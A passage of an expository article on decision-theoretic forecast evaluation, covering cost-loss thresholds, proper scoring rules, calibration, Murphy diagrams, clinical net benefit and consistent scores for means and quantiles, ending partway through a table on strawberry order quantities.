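# Training predictive models whose users have unknown and differing loss functions

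## One forecast, many users: the problem and its basic terms

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, such as rain tomorrow, a disease in a patient, or an error in a piece of text. The people who act on these estimates usually differ in how much they lose from each kind of error. A road authority that leaves a road ungritted on an icy night risks a pile-up, while gritting a dry road wastes some salt. A concert promoter may lose more by cancelling an outdoor show on a day that stays dry than by going ahead in the rain. The model's developer seldom knows these losses but has to train the model anyway. Statisticians, meteorologists, economists and computer scientists have given different answers to what the training should aim for.

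Weather forecasting is the standard example. Google is building Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* into Search, Maps and Gemini, which billions of people use, and also offers it to companies, so a solar farm operator and someone choosing a coat may act on the same output. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives epidemic forecasts and language models as further examples. For a language model, the forecast might be the probability that an answer contains an error, which the reader uses to decide whether to trust the answer or look for help.

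### Users, losses and thresholds

A user is any person or system that chooses an action after seeing the model's report. The user's loss function assigns a number to each action under each outcome, with higher numbers for worse results. (Some authors use a utility function instead, which is a loss function with the sign reversed.) The user's best response is the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated as if the report were true.

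Suppose the model reports a 30% chance of rain. Protection, such as a tarpaulin over a building site, costs c whether or not it rains. Going without protection costs nothing if it stays dry and 1 if it rains. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss without protection is p, so the user should protect whenever p is greater than c. The user's threshold, the probability above which they should protect, is therefore c. Three users with different costs of protection use the same report as follows.

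| Cost of protection, c | Expected loss if protected | Expected loss if unprotected | Best response at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | protect |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | go without |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | go without |

At 60% the second user would protect as well, and at 90% all three would.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, gathered ratios from the few studies that had applied the model to real businesses: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning weather model of that name, treats ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather.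 These ratios are low because the threatened loss is much larger than the cost of preventing it.

The probability at which a person acts, their threshold, can vary from one decision to another, and people facing the same decision can have different thresholds. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, in *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, asked 74 people at a public science event when they would act. Most would plan a day at the beach only once the chance of good weather passed about 70%, but would leave a campsite at a much lower chance of dangerous wind. One participant, who talked of making an adventure of it, would have stayed at the campsite until the danger was very likely.

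### Why the true probability serves everyone

There is one report that suits all of these users. Let x stand for everything the model takes in about a case and y for the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Let p\*(x) be the true conditional probability of rain given x. Write a(p) for a user's best response to a report p, and ℓ(a, y) for that user's loss. Then for any other report p(x):

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a(p^*(x)),y)\mid x]=\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,y)\mid x]\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(a(p(x)),y)\mid x]$$

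$$\text{and, averaging over all } x,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(a(p^*(x)),y)]\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(a(p(x)),y)].$$

The equality in the first line follows from the definition of a best response, because a user who has the true probability picks the action with the lowest true expected loss. Neither line depends on the choice of loss function ℓ. The result therefore holds for both the raisin grower and the road authority, without either accepting a higher loss for the other's sake, whether they have two actions or two hundred.

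Nobody knows p\*. A developer sees only outcomes, such as whether it rained on a given day. With finitely many past days to learn from, some gap between the report and p\* remains. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, when losses lie between 0 and 1, the largest extra loss that any user can suffer is at most twice the average gap and at least the square of the average gap divided by 210. The developer therefore cannot satisfy every possible user without closing the gap. Closing it can require a lot of data. If the developer can assume only that p\* varies smoothly with k input variables, the error from n training cases can shrink no faster than n to the power −1/(k+2). With ten inputs, halving the error at that rate takes about 4,000 times as much data.

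Even with more data, training may not find p\*, because the family of models the developer chose to search may not contain it. Training then finds, at best, the member closest to p\*, and as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, the training loss determines what "closest" means. A different loss can pick a different member. The search is also imperfect. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train four copies of their weather model from different starting points and pool the forecasts to represent the uncertainty that comes from finite data and imperfect learning.

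### Where the errors fall

In the earlier example, where the true chance of rain is 0.3, suppose the model is off by 0.25. If it reports 0.55, the user with c = 0.5 protects and pays 0.5, when going without protection would have cost 0.3 on average. If it reports 0.05, the user with c = 0.1 stops protecting and expects to lose 0.3 instead of 0.1. Both errors add 0.2 to one user's expected cost, but they affect different users, and in each case the other two act as they would have with the correct forecast. A report of 0.45 is also wrong, but it adds no cost because it changes none of the three users' decisions.

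Regret is the extra loss a user incurs compared with a stated alternative, which here is acting on the true probability. A user with two actions has this kind of regret only when the reported and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the user's threshold.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found the same pattern in real forecasts. They compared the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen, on European weather in 2021. The two had similar overall scores for temperature forecasts fifteen days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Switching to the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and raised them by up to 11% for growers of crops that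 mild cold can harm. Raeth and Ludwig could find no published cost functions, so they made up plausible ones. They also checked the two models against different records of the observed weather, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a developer looking only at the overall scores would not have seen that the choice of model mattered to users.

### Scores, calibration and accuracy

To train or compare models, a developer needs a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each pair of report and outcome. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the model reports the true probability, and strictly proper if it is lowest only then. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, so a report of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. If the true chance of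 rain is 0.3, that report averages 0.21, while a report of 0.5 averages 0.25. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 0.3 gets about 1.20 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome looks just as reasonable but is not proper. If the true chance is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while always reporting 0 gives an average of 0.3. A model trained on this penalty would therefore push its forecasts too far toward 0 or 1.

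The inequality in the proof above means that a user's loss, after a best response to the forecast, is also a proper scoring rule. It is usually not strictly proper. For example, the user with c = 0.5 has the same loss whether the report is 0.45 or the true 0.3.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of them. The expected calibration error is the average gap between reported probability and observed frequency. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 chance of rain on fifty days, of which twenty are wet, and 0.8 on another fifty, of which forty are wet. The observed frequencies are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05. Calibration is useful to users because, as Gopalan and Hu show, someone who has only a calibrated report to go on can do no better than best respond to it.

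Calibration alone is not enough, however. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a model reports 0.3 every day. This base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The user with c = 0.1 protects every day and loses 0.1 a day, while the other two never protect and lose 0.3 a day on average. A second model correctly assigns a 60% chance of rain to half the days and no chance to the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated, but the first user's average loss drops to 0.05 and the second's to 0.25. The third user still never protects and gains nothing. Expected calibration error is zero for both models, but the Brier score is 0.21 for the first and 0.12 for the second.

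A forecaster with a better Brier score can still leave some users worse off. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example with a user who places bets, and it carries over to the rain example. Half of all days are wet, and a forecaster always reports 0 or 1 and is correct 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, against 0.25 for reporting the base rate of 0.5 every day. With the base-rate report, the user with c = 0.1 always protects and loses 0.1 a day. With the 0-or-1 forecasts, the same user goes unprotected on half the days, a fifth of which turn out wet. The average loss rises to 0.15 a day, a regret of 0.05 against the base-rate forecaster. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that no single bounded proper score rules out such cases.

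Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of yes/no calls that turn out right. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set out the known result that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising the loss of a user for whom both kinds of error are equally harmful, and whose threshold is therefore 0.5. On the 30% day the accurate call is "dry", which will be right seven times in ten. The user with c = 0.1 who follows it expects to lose 0.3 instead of 0.1. Accuracy also gives a developer no reason to distinguish a 5% day from a 45% day, since both are called "dry", though this user needs to treat them differently. In practice, developers mostly train on log loss or squared error and use accuracy later to choose between finished models. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024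 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

A yes/no forecast can still help some other users. Richardson examined ECMWF forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes/no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 did no better than they would have by always protecting or never protecting. When each user applied their own threshold to probabilities from the same forecasting system, everyone gained, and a much wider range of users got some benefit. AI forecasts show a similar gap. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), yes/no forecasts one day ahead from a model called Aardvark have value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and a newer probabilistic system has value between 0.01 and 0.89. These two systems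 differ in more than the form of their output, so Richardson's comparison better isolates the effect of using probabilities.

A developer who accepts that some error will remain has five main ways of deciding where it should fall:

1. Train on one strictly proper score, which in effect averages over many possible thresholds, and let users apply their own.
2. Name the quantity that users need, such as the amount of rain that only one day in ten exceeds, and train on a score that is best when the model reports exactly that quantity.
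3. Require the model to be calibrated, at least as far as users' decisions can detect a failure.
4. Train an omnipredictor, a model whose reports serve every user in a broad family nearly as well as the best of a set of simpler predictors picked for that user.
5. Find out what the users stand to lose and train on the decision itself.

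## Train on one strictly proper score and let users choose their thresholds

In the first approach, the developer picks one strictly proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss, trains the model to minimize its average score on past cases, and publishes the probabilities. Each user decides whether to act by comparing the published probability with their own threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's costs. A raisin grower can keep their costs secret. If salt becomes more expensive, a road authority can raise its threshold without asking for a new model. New users can use the same forecasts as everyone else. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) note that national weather centres are often in this position because many different communities use their forecasts, and that costs may also be unknown or confidential.

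With enough data, a model trained this way finds the true probabilities, provided the family of models it searches contains them. Any strictly proper score will do. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also give the converse: a score that leads to the true probabilities for every possible relation between inputs and outcomes must be strictly proper. Training on log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting statistical models. (Whether a model that falls short of the truth at least ends up calibrated is a separate question.)

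A model whose probabilities are slightly wrong is still useful, whatever threshold a user chooses. A probability that is off by e adds e² to the expected Brier score. For a user who decides whether to protect against an event, and loses 1 if it happens while they are unprotected, acting on that probability instead of the true one adds at most e to their expected loss. The average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so the user's average regret is at most the square root of the model's excess Brier score, the difference between its score and the score the true probabilities would get. If the excess is 0.0004, for example, no such user loses more than an extra 0.02 per decision on average.

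The developer cannot observe this excess, because even the true probabilities can have a Brier score above zero. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that when half the cases are positive, the true probabilities score 0.25 on average if every case is a coin toss but 0 if every outcome is certain. Comparing two models on the same cases suggests which has the smaller excess, but not how large either excess is.

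### Every proper score is an average over users

For yes/no outcomes, there is an exact link between proper scores and users' losses. Take the user from the rain example, who can pay c for protection or risk losing 1. Subtract what this user would have paid with perfect foresight, which is c on a wet day and nothing on a dry one. What remains is the cost of the user's mistakes:

$$L_c(p,y)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>c \quad\text{(false alarm)}\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le c \quad\text{(miss)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

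The amount subtracted does not depend on the forecast, so it has no effect on which forecast is better for this user. Now give each threshold c a weight w(c), which may be zero but not negative, and add up the losses. On a dry day, only users with thresholds below the report p suffer a false alarm. On a wet day, only those with thresholds of p or more miss the rain. The totals are therefore

$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

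With equal weights, w(c) = 1, the integrals come to p²/2 on a dry day and (1−p)²/2 on a wet one, which is half the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)), they become

$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c}=-\ln(1-p), \qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\ln p,$$

which is log loss.

The argument also runs backwards, from any proper score to a set of weights. Suppose S is smooth and gives a penalty of zero to a confident report that turns out right. If the true probability is p\*, the expected score of a report p is p\*S(p,1) + (1−p\*)S(p,0). Because S is proper, this is lowest at p = p\*, so its slope there must be zero:

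$$p\,S'(p,1)+(1-p)\,S'(p,0)=0 \quad\text{for every } p.$$

Define w(p) as S′(p,0)/p. The equation then gives S′(p,1) = −(1−p)w(p), and integrating the two slopes recovers the formulas above. If the true probability is p\*, the slope of the expected score is w(p)(p − p\*). A negative weight would therefore let a forecaster improve their expected score by moving away from the truth, which a proper score rules out. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. The formulas also cover scores that jump, which have a lump of weight at a single threshold. A lump at 0.5 gives half the error rate, so accuracy serves only users with that threshold.

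Flores and colleagues trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who first wrote proper scores as integrals of this kind in 1966. Savage interpreted the variable c as a rate of substitution in 1971, and Schervish recognised in 1989 that the integral runs over two-action decisions with different losses.

Integrating the slope from p\* to p gives the price of an error:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(p,y)]-\mathbb{E}[S(p^*,y)]=\int_{p^*}^{p}(c-p^*)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

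Each user misled by the report contributes their regret, which is the distance from their threshold to the true probability, multiplied by their weight.

Flores and colleagues omit the half when they state the Brier result, equating the score with the average loss over evenly spread thresholds, but the last line of their proof gives twice that average. The forecaster in the earlier example who always reports 0 or 1 raises a false alarm on one day in ten and misses rain on another one in ten. A user with threshold c loses 0.1c + 0.1(1−c), which is 0.1 whatever c is. The average over thresholds is therefore 0.1, half the Brier score of 0.2. Doubling a score doesn't change any ranking, but a developer who wants to convert a Brier score into users' average loss has to halve it.

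### Choosing a score means choosing whose errors count

Suppose the true chance of frost is 3% and the model reports 1%. Users with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03 then fail to protect against frost when they should. On another night the true chance is 53% and the model reports 51%, so users with thresholds between 0.51 and 0.53 make the same mistake. Both errors add 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. The first adds about 0.0132 to the expected log loss, roughly 16 times the 0.0008 added by the second. Training on log loss therefore pushes the model much harder to correct the first error.

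The weights explain the difference. Those for the spherical score, another strictly proper score, come from the same formula and are 1/(c²+(1−c)²)^{3/2}.

| Threshold | Weight in Brier score | Weight in log loss | Weight in spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks models, so what matters is the relative weights within each column. The Brier score puts only an eighth of its weight on thresholds up to 0.125, a range that covers all the business ratios Richardson collected, including those for raisins and road gritting. Log loss gives the thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as those from 0.5 to 0.91.

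The formula for L_c sets every user's loss from being caught unprotected to 1, so the weight on a threshold combines the number of users there with the size of their stakes. Ten airports might deserve more weight than a thousand gardeners. Flores and colleagues list a related assumption, that protection costs the same whether or not the event occurs.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains what the weights mean. Someone may think the chance of rain is 30% without yet knowing whether they will have to decide about an umbrella, a car journey or a bet. They can value that belief by averaging the losses over the decisions they expect to face, and the average is a proper score. The right score depends on those decisions, so any proper score could be right for somebody. A developer with unknown users is in much the same position, and so is one who uses a proper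 score to reward a language model for stating its confidence. A developer who picks the default score in a software package is still guessing about thresholds, even if they don't realize it.

The weights also determine which direction of error is penalized less. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares forecasts that miss the true probability by equal amounts on either side. The Brier score rates them equally, log loss favors the one nearer 0.5, and the spherical score favors the more confident one. Machete also proves that the Brier score and log loss can rank two forecasts differently. If the true chance is 0.9, a report of 0.94 adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score and a report of 0.85 adds 0.0025, so 0.94 is better. The same reports add 0.0119 and 0.0109 to expected log loss, so 0.85 is better. The 0.94 report misleads users with thresholds between 0.90 and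 0.94, which log loss weights more heavily than those between 0.85 and 0.90.

Hoessly repeats a published example in which an event has a 10% chance, one model reports 0 and another reports 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the model that reports 0 scores better. But that model is worse for the orchard owner with a threshold of 0.03, because it leaves the orchard unprotected, and its expected log loss is infinite.

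These disagreements affect training as well as evaluation. Suppose half of all nights have a 3% chance of frost and half have a 53% chance, and the developer can choose between only two models. Model A reports 1% and 53%, and model B reports 3% and 47%. On the nights where its probability is wrong, A adds an average of 0.0004 to the Brier score and B adds 0.0036, so training on the Brier score selects A. On the same nights, A adds an average of 0.0132 to the log loss and B adds 0.0072, so training on log loss selects B. More data would not make the two scores agree, because neither model reports the true probability on every night. As Waghmare and Ziegel say, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and the choice of score has to suit the application.

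Forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature, raise the same problem. They are commonly scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the event "the outcome is at most x" over every value of x. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two wrong forecasts of a quantity whose true distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One forecast is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. For a factor of 2, the wide forecast is better under log loss (1.74 against 2.23), but the narrow one is better under the CRPS (0.61 against 0.66). The true chance of an outcome above 2 is 2.3%, while the wide forecast puts it at 16% and the narrow one at about 3 in 100,000. The wide forecast's error in that probability is much larger when squared, but the narrow forecast incurs a severe log loss whenever such an outcome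 occurs.

Du recommends always reporting log loss, because it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Du fairly warns that the CRPS can give a good score to a forecast that assigned the outcome no probability, so long as the outcome fell near the middle of the forecast. But Du's claim that scores other than log loss lack a meaningful interpretation for decision support seems too strong. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so it is also an average of two-action users' losses, taken over every cut-off x and every threshold. Ehm and colleagues explain that with three or more categories, no comparably simple family of users seems able to generate all the proper scores, so a developer can't tell as easily whose errors a score counts.

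### Comparing two models at every threshold

A developer can avoid choosing weights, at least when comparing finished models, by plotting the average of L_c against c for each model. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram. The area under a model's curve is half its Brier score. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model is at least as good for every two-action user, and therefore under every proper score. If the curves cross, each model is better for some users and under some proper scores.

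The forecaster who always reports 0 or 1 and the one who reports 0.5 every day give a simple Murphy diagram:

| Threshold | Average loss, 0-or-1 forecasts | Average loss, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The 0-or-1 forecasts are better than the constant forecast for users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and worse for everyone else. They have a better Brier score, but their log loss is infinite, compared with 0.69 for the constant forecast.

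With real records, the developer needs to check the curves only at and just below the probabilities that the two models reported, because each curve is straight in between. Ehm and colleagues used such curves to compare a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates. Both forecast whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, over 186 quarters up to mid-2014. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, so no user had a reason to prefer the model on that record. But the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds, and the professionals had access to news from within the quarter that the model did not use.

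Such clean results may be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues also examined an artificial data set, built to resemble a public forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 world events. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters had one member who was at least as good as the other at every threshold. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each beat everyone else at some thresholds. With only 21 events, some of these changes in ranking could easily be due to chance.

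A forecast is ideal if it equals the true probability given the information it uses. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that when two forecasts are ideal and one uses all of the other's information and more, the better-informed one is at least as good under every proper score, so the choice of score cannot affect their ranking. This is why, in the earlier example, the model that separated wet days from dry ones left no user worse off than the base rate did. However, real forecasts are seldom ideal, and competing ones often draw on different information.

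### The medical objection

The sharpest criticism of relying on the Brier score comes from medicine. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider surgeons deciding whether to remove lymph nodes in case a cancer has spread, as it has in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is relatively benign, so it makes sense to remove them when the probability of spread exceeds a threshold of about 5%. That threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

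Of the two available tests, the sensitive one detects 95% of cases but raises a false alarm for half of healthy patients. The specific one detects only 50% of cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. Because most patients are healthy, the specific test has a much better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41) if a positive result counts as a predicted probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. Treating nobody also scores far better (0.20) than treating everybody (0.80), although treating everybody is the more sensible policy here.

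Assel and colleagues instead recommend net benefit, which is the share of all patients who are correctly treated minus c/(1−c) times the share treated unnecessarily. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.19 − 0.40/19, or about 0.169, for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific test. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit against the threshold over the range that doctors consider reasonable. Flores and colleagues show that this plot is closely related to the Murphy diagram, because net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus the average L_c divided by 1−c. At any one threshold, the two rank models identically.

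The loss formula explains the disagreement. Users' average loss is 0.40c + 0.01(1−c) with the sensitive test and 0.04c + 0.10(1−c) with the specific test. The two losses are equal at c = 0.2, and the sensitive test is better below that. The Brier score puts four-fifths of its weight on thresholds above 0.2, which belong to patients who would refuse the operation unless the risk were over 20%. The test with the better Brier score is the right one for people spread evenly over all thresholds, but the surgeons' patients are not spread evenly.

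Some of the harm also comes from reporting each result as 0 or 1 instead of as a probability. After a negative result on the specific test, the true risk is still 11.6%. A surgeon who saw that figure would operate on everyone, which would raise the net benefit from 0.098 to 0.158 and close most of the gap with the sensitive test.

Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt. They say they have no general argument against it and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found. In the paper's cancer example, the F1 score was highest for a test with greater specificity,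 even though missing a cancer could be fatal.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and respond by restricting the weights. If plausible thresholds run from a to b, a developer can average users' losses over that range alone:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb{E}[L_c(p,y)]\,dc=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar p)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^2]}{2(b-a)}.$$

Here p̄ is the report clipped to the range from a to b, and ȳ is the outcome clipped the same way. Their statement of the result again omits the 2. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average loss is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one, which agrees with the surgeons. Flores and colleagues also offer a version for log loss. They prefer both to an average of net benefit, because net benefit measures each patient's outcomes in units of what that patient gains from a needed treatment, and those units vary with how much the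 patient minds the side effects.

Flores and colleagues tried the restricted scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above some threshold, and guidelines and researchers have suggested 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Three ordinary models had almost identical Brier scores of 0.0263. A fourth, trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%, had a much worse Brier score (0.0415) and a much worse log loss. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, however, its average loss was about 18% lower than that of the others, and moderate changes to the range did not alter the ranking.

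The fourth model is the better choice for doctors deciding about tamoxifen, but other users have reason to be wary of it. A gap of 0.0152 in Brier score means that the model's reported risks differ from the true risks by a root-mean-square difference of at least 12 percentage points, for a disease that affects roughly 3% of the women in the data. A woman who would accept a more burdensome treatment only if her risk were at least 10% could be badly misled if she trusted the reported risk.

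The same problem arises if a developer trains on a restricted score alone, since it is proper but not strictly proper. When the true risk is below a, the lowest threshold in the range, every report from 0 to a scores equally well. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score would make the total strictly proper, because every threshold would then have some weight. But a developer can only restrict the score if they know a plausible range of thresholds. Doctors can often supply one for a single treatment, whereas a weather service with millions of users may have no range narrower than 0 to 1.

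Most researchers do not evaluate their models with any proper score. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that fewer than 15% of those with yes/no classifiers reported one, and fewer than 5% at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Of the relevant ICML papers, 56% reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 79% reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The survey used a language model to read the papers, and Flores and colleagues checked only a handful of its readings by hand.

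AUC depends only on the order of the reports. Halving every reported risk leaves it unchanged, though many users would then act differently. Flores and colleagues recount the statistician David Hand's result that evaluating a calibrated model by AUC amounts to averaging users' losses over thresholds distributed like the model's reports. If a model often reports 2%, thresholds near 2% get a lot of weight, regardless of what patients stand to lose.

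## Name the quantity users need and score it consistently

Some users need an amount more than a probability, such as a shopkeeper deciding how many crates of strawberries to order or a bank asking how much it could lose. In the second approach, the developer names one feature of the probability distribution (a "functional"), such as its mean or median, and trains the model to report it.

### Asking for "a forecast" is not enough

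Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a single-number forecast means little unless the forecaster knows the score in advance or is asked for a particular functional. Murphy and Daan similarly wrote in 1985 that forecasters need a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the mean, and a score that matches it. Without a directive, some forecasters may report means, others medians, and others cautiously high values. Their scores then depend on how they interpreted the question as well as on their skill.

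Gneiting demonstrated the problem by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a random draw Z from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², so the expected value on any day is that day's σ². Each day's σ² is 0.20 times the previous day's Z², plus 0.75 times the previous day's σ², plus 0.05. A "statistician" knows σ² and reports it every day. An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Gneiting scored them on squared error, absolute error, percentage error (absolute error divided by the outcome) and relative error (absolute error divided by the forecast). The last row of the table is for a forecaster who also knows σ² but tailors the forecast to each score.

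| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Tailored to each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist and the optimist both ignore the data. Even so, the pessimist beats the statistician on percentage error and, narrowly, on absolute error, and the optimist beats both of them on relative error.

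This happens because each score has a different best forecast. The expected squared error of a forecast x has slope 2(x − E[Y]), which is zero at the mean. The expected absolute error has slope P(Y < x) − P(Y > x), which is zero at the median. The median here is only 0.455σ², because most values are small and a few are very large. The statistician's forecasts are well above the median and the pessimist's are usually below it, and their average absolute errors happen to be about the same.

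Percentage error divides by the outcome, which is almost zero on some days. Those days dominate the average because their scores are roughly the forecast divided by a tiny number. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's score is also about 100 times as large. The best strategy is to report the smallest positive number possible, and the tailored forecaster reported 0.0000000001. High forecasts score better under relative error because it divides by the forecast, and the best forecast is 2.366σ².

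Businesses often use percentage error to evaluate forecasts. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents did. A company that picks its sales model by percentage error will probably get forecasts that are too low. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Its staff could not have minimized both with the same estimates, because a different functional minimizes each one.

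### Scores that match a mean or a quantile

A scoring function is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional always gives the lowest expected score. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected score. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

The mean is elicitable, and squared error is only one of the scores that will do. Savage showed in 1971 that, apart from some technical conditions, a score is consistent for the mean exactly when it can be written as

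$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\big[\phi(x)+(y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big]$$

for some convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never curves downward. These are called Bregman functions, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error. If the true mean is m, the price of reporting x instead is

$$\mathbb{E}[S(x,Y)]-\mathbb{E}[S(m,Y)]=\phi(m)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(m-x).$$

The right-hand side is the height of the curve φ above its tangent at x, measured at m. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so this height is never negative. The probability of rain is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, so the proper scores for yes/no events are Bregman functions too. The weight w(c) on each threshold in the earlier formulas is the second derivative of φ.

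The α-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. The consistent scores for it, again under technical conditions, are

$$S(x,y)=(\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y)),$$

where the first term contains a 1 if x ≥ y and a 0 otherwise, and g never decreases. The usual choice is g(x) = x. A forecast that is too high then costs 1 − α per unit of error, and one that is too low costs α per unit. The expected score has slope P(Y ≤ x) − α, which is zero at the α-quantile.

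Gneiting derives such families with a method from Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. The method starts with an expression V(x, y) that averages zero exactly when x is the right report. For the mean, V is x − y, and for a quantile, it is the bracketed term containing the 1 or 0. A smooth consistent score must also have an average slope of zero at that x. Checking cases with only two possible outcomes shows that the slope must equal V(x, y) times a factor that depends only on x. Integrating the slope gives the two formulas above.

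Some users need only the mean. An investor who can pay a fixed price for an asset that will bring in Y should buy whenever the mean of Y exceeds the price, so the same correct mean serves investors who face different prices. Ehm and colleagues prove that every consistent score for the mean is a weighted average, over different prices, of such investors' losses from wrong decisions.

### Three shops and one demand forecast

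A shopkeeper deciding how much to order needs a quantile of demand rather than the mean. Suppose three shops face the same distribution of demand for strawberries tomorrow: a 20% chance of 20 crates, 35% of 40, 20% of 60, 15% of 100 and 10% of 200, with a mean of 65. The first shop has to throw away unsold crates, while the third can return them for almost a full refund. If each unsold crate costs a shop u and each missed sale costs it m, its loss is the piecewise linear score above with α = m/(u + m), multiplied by u + m. Its best order is the α-quantile of demand.

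| Cost of an unsold crate | Cost of a missed sale | Quantile needed | Best order | Expected loss, best order | Expected loss, ordering 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $2 | 0.10 | 20 | $90 | $375 |
| $10 | $10 | 0.50 | 40 | $330 | $375 |
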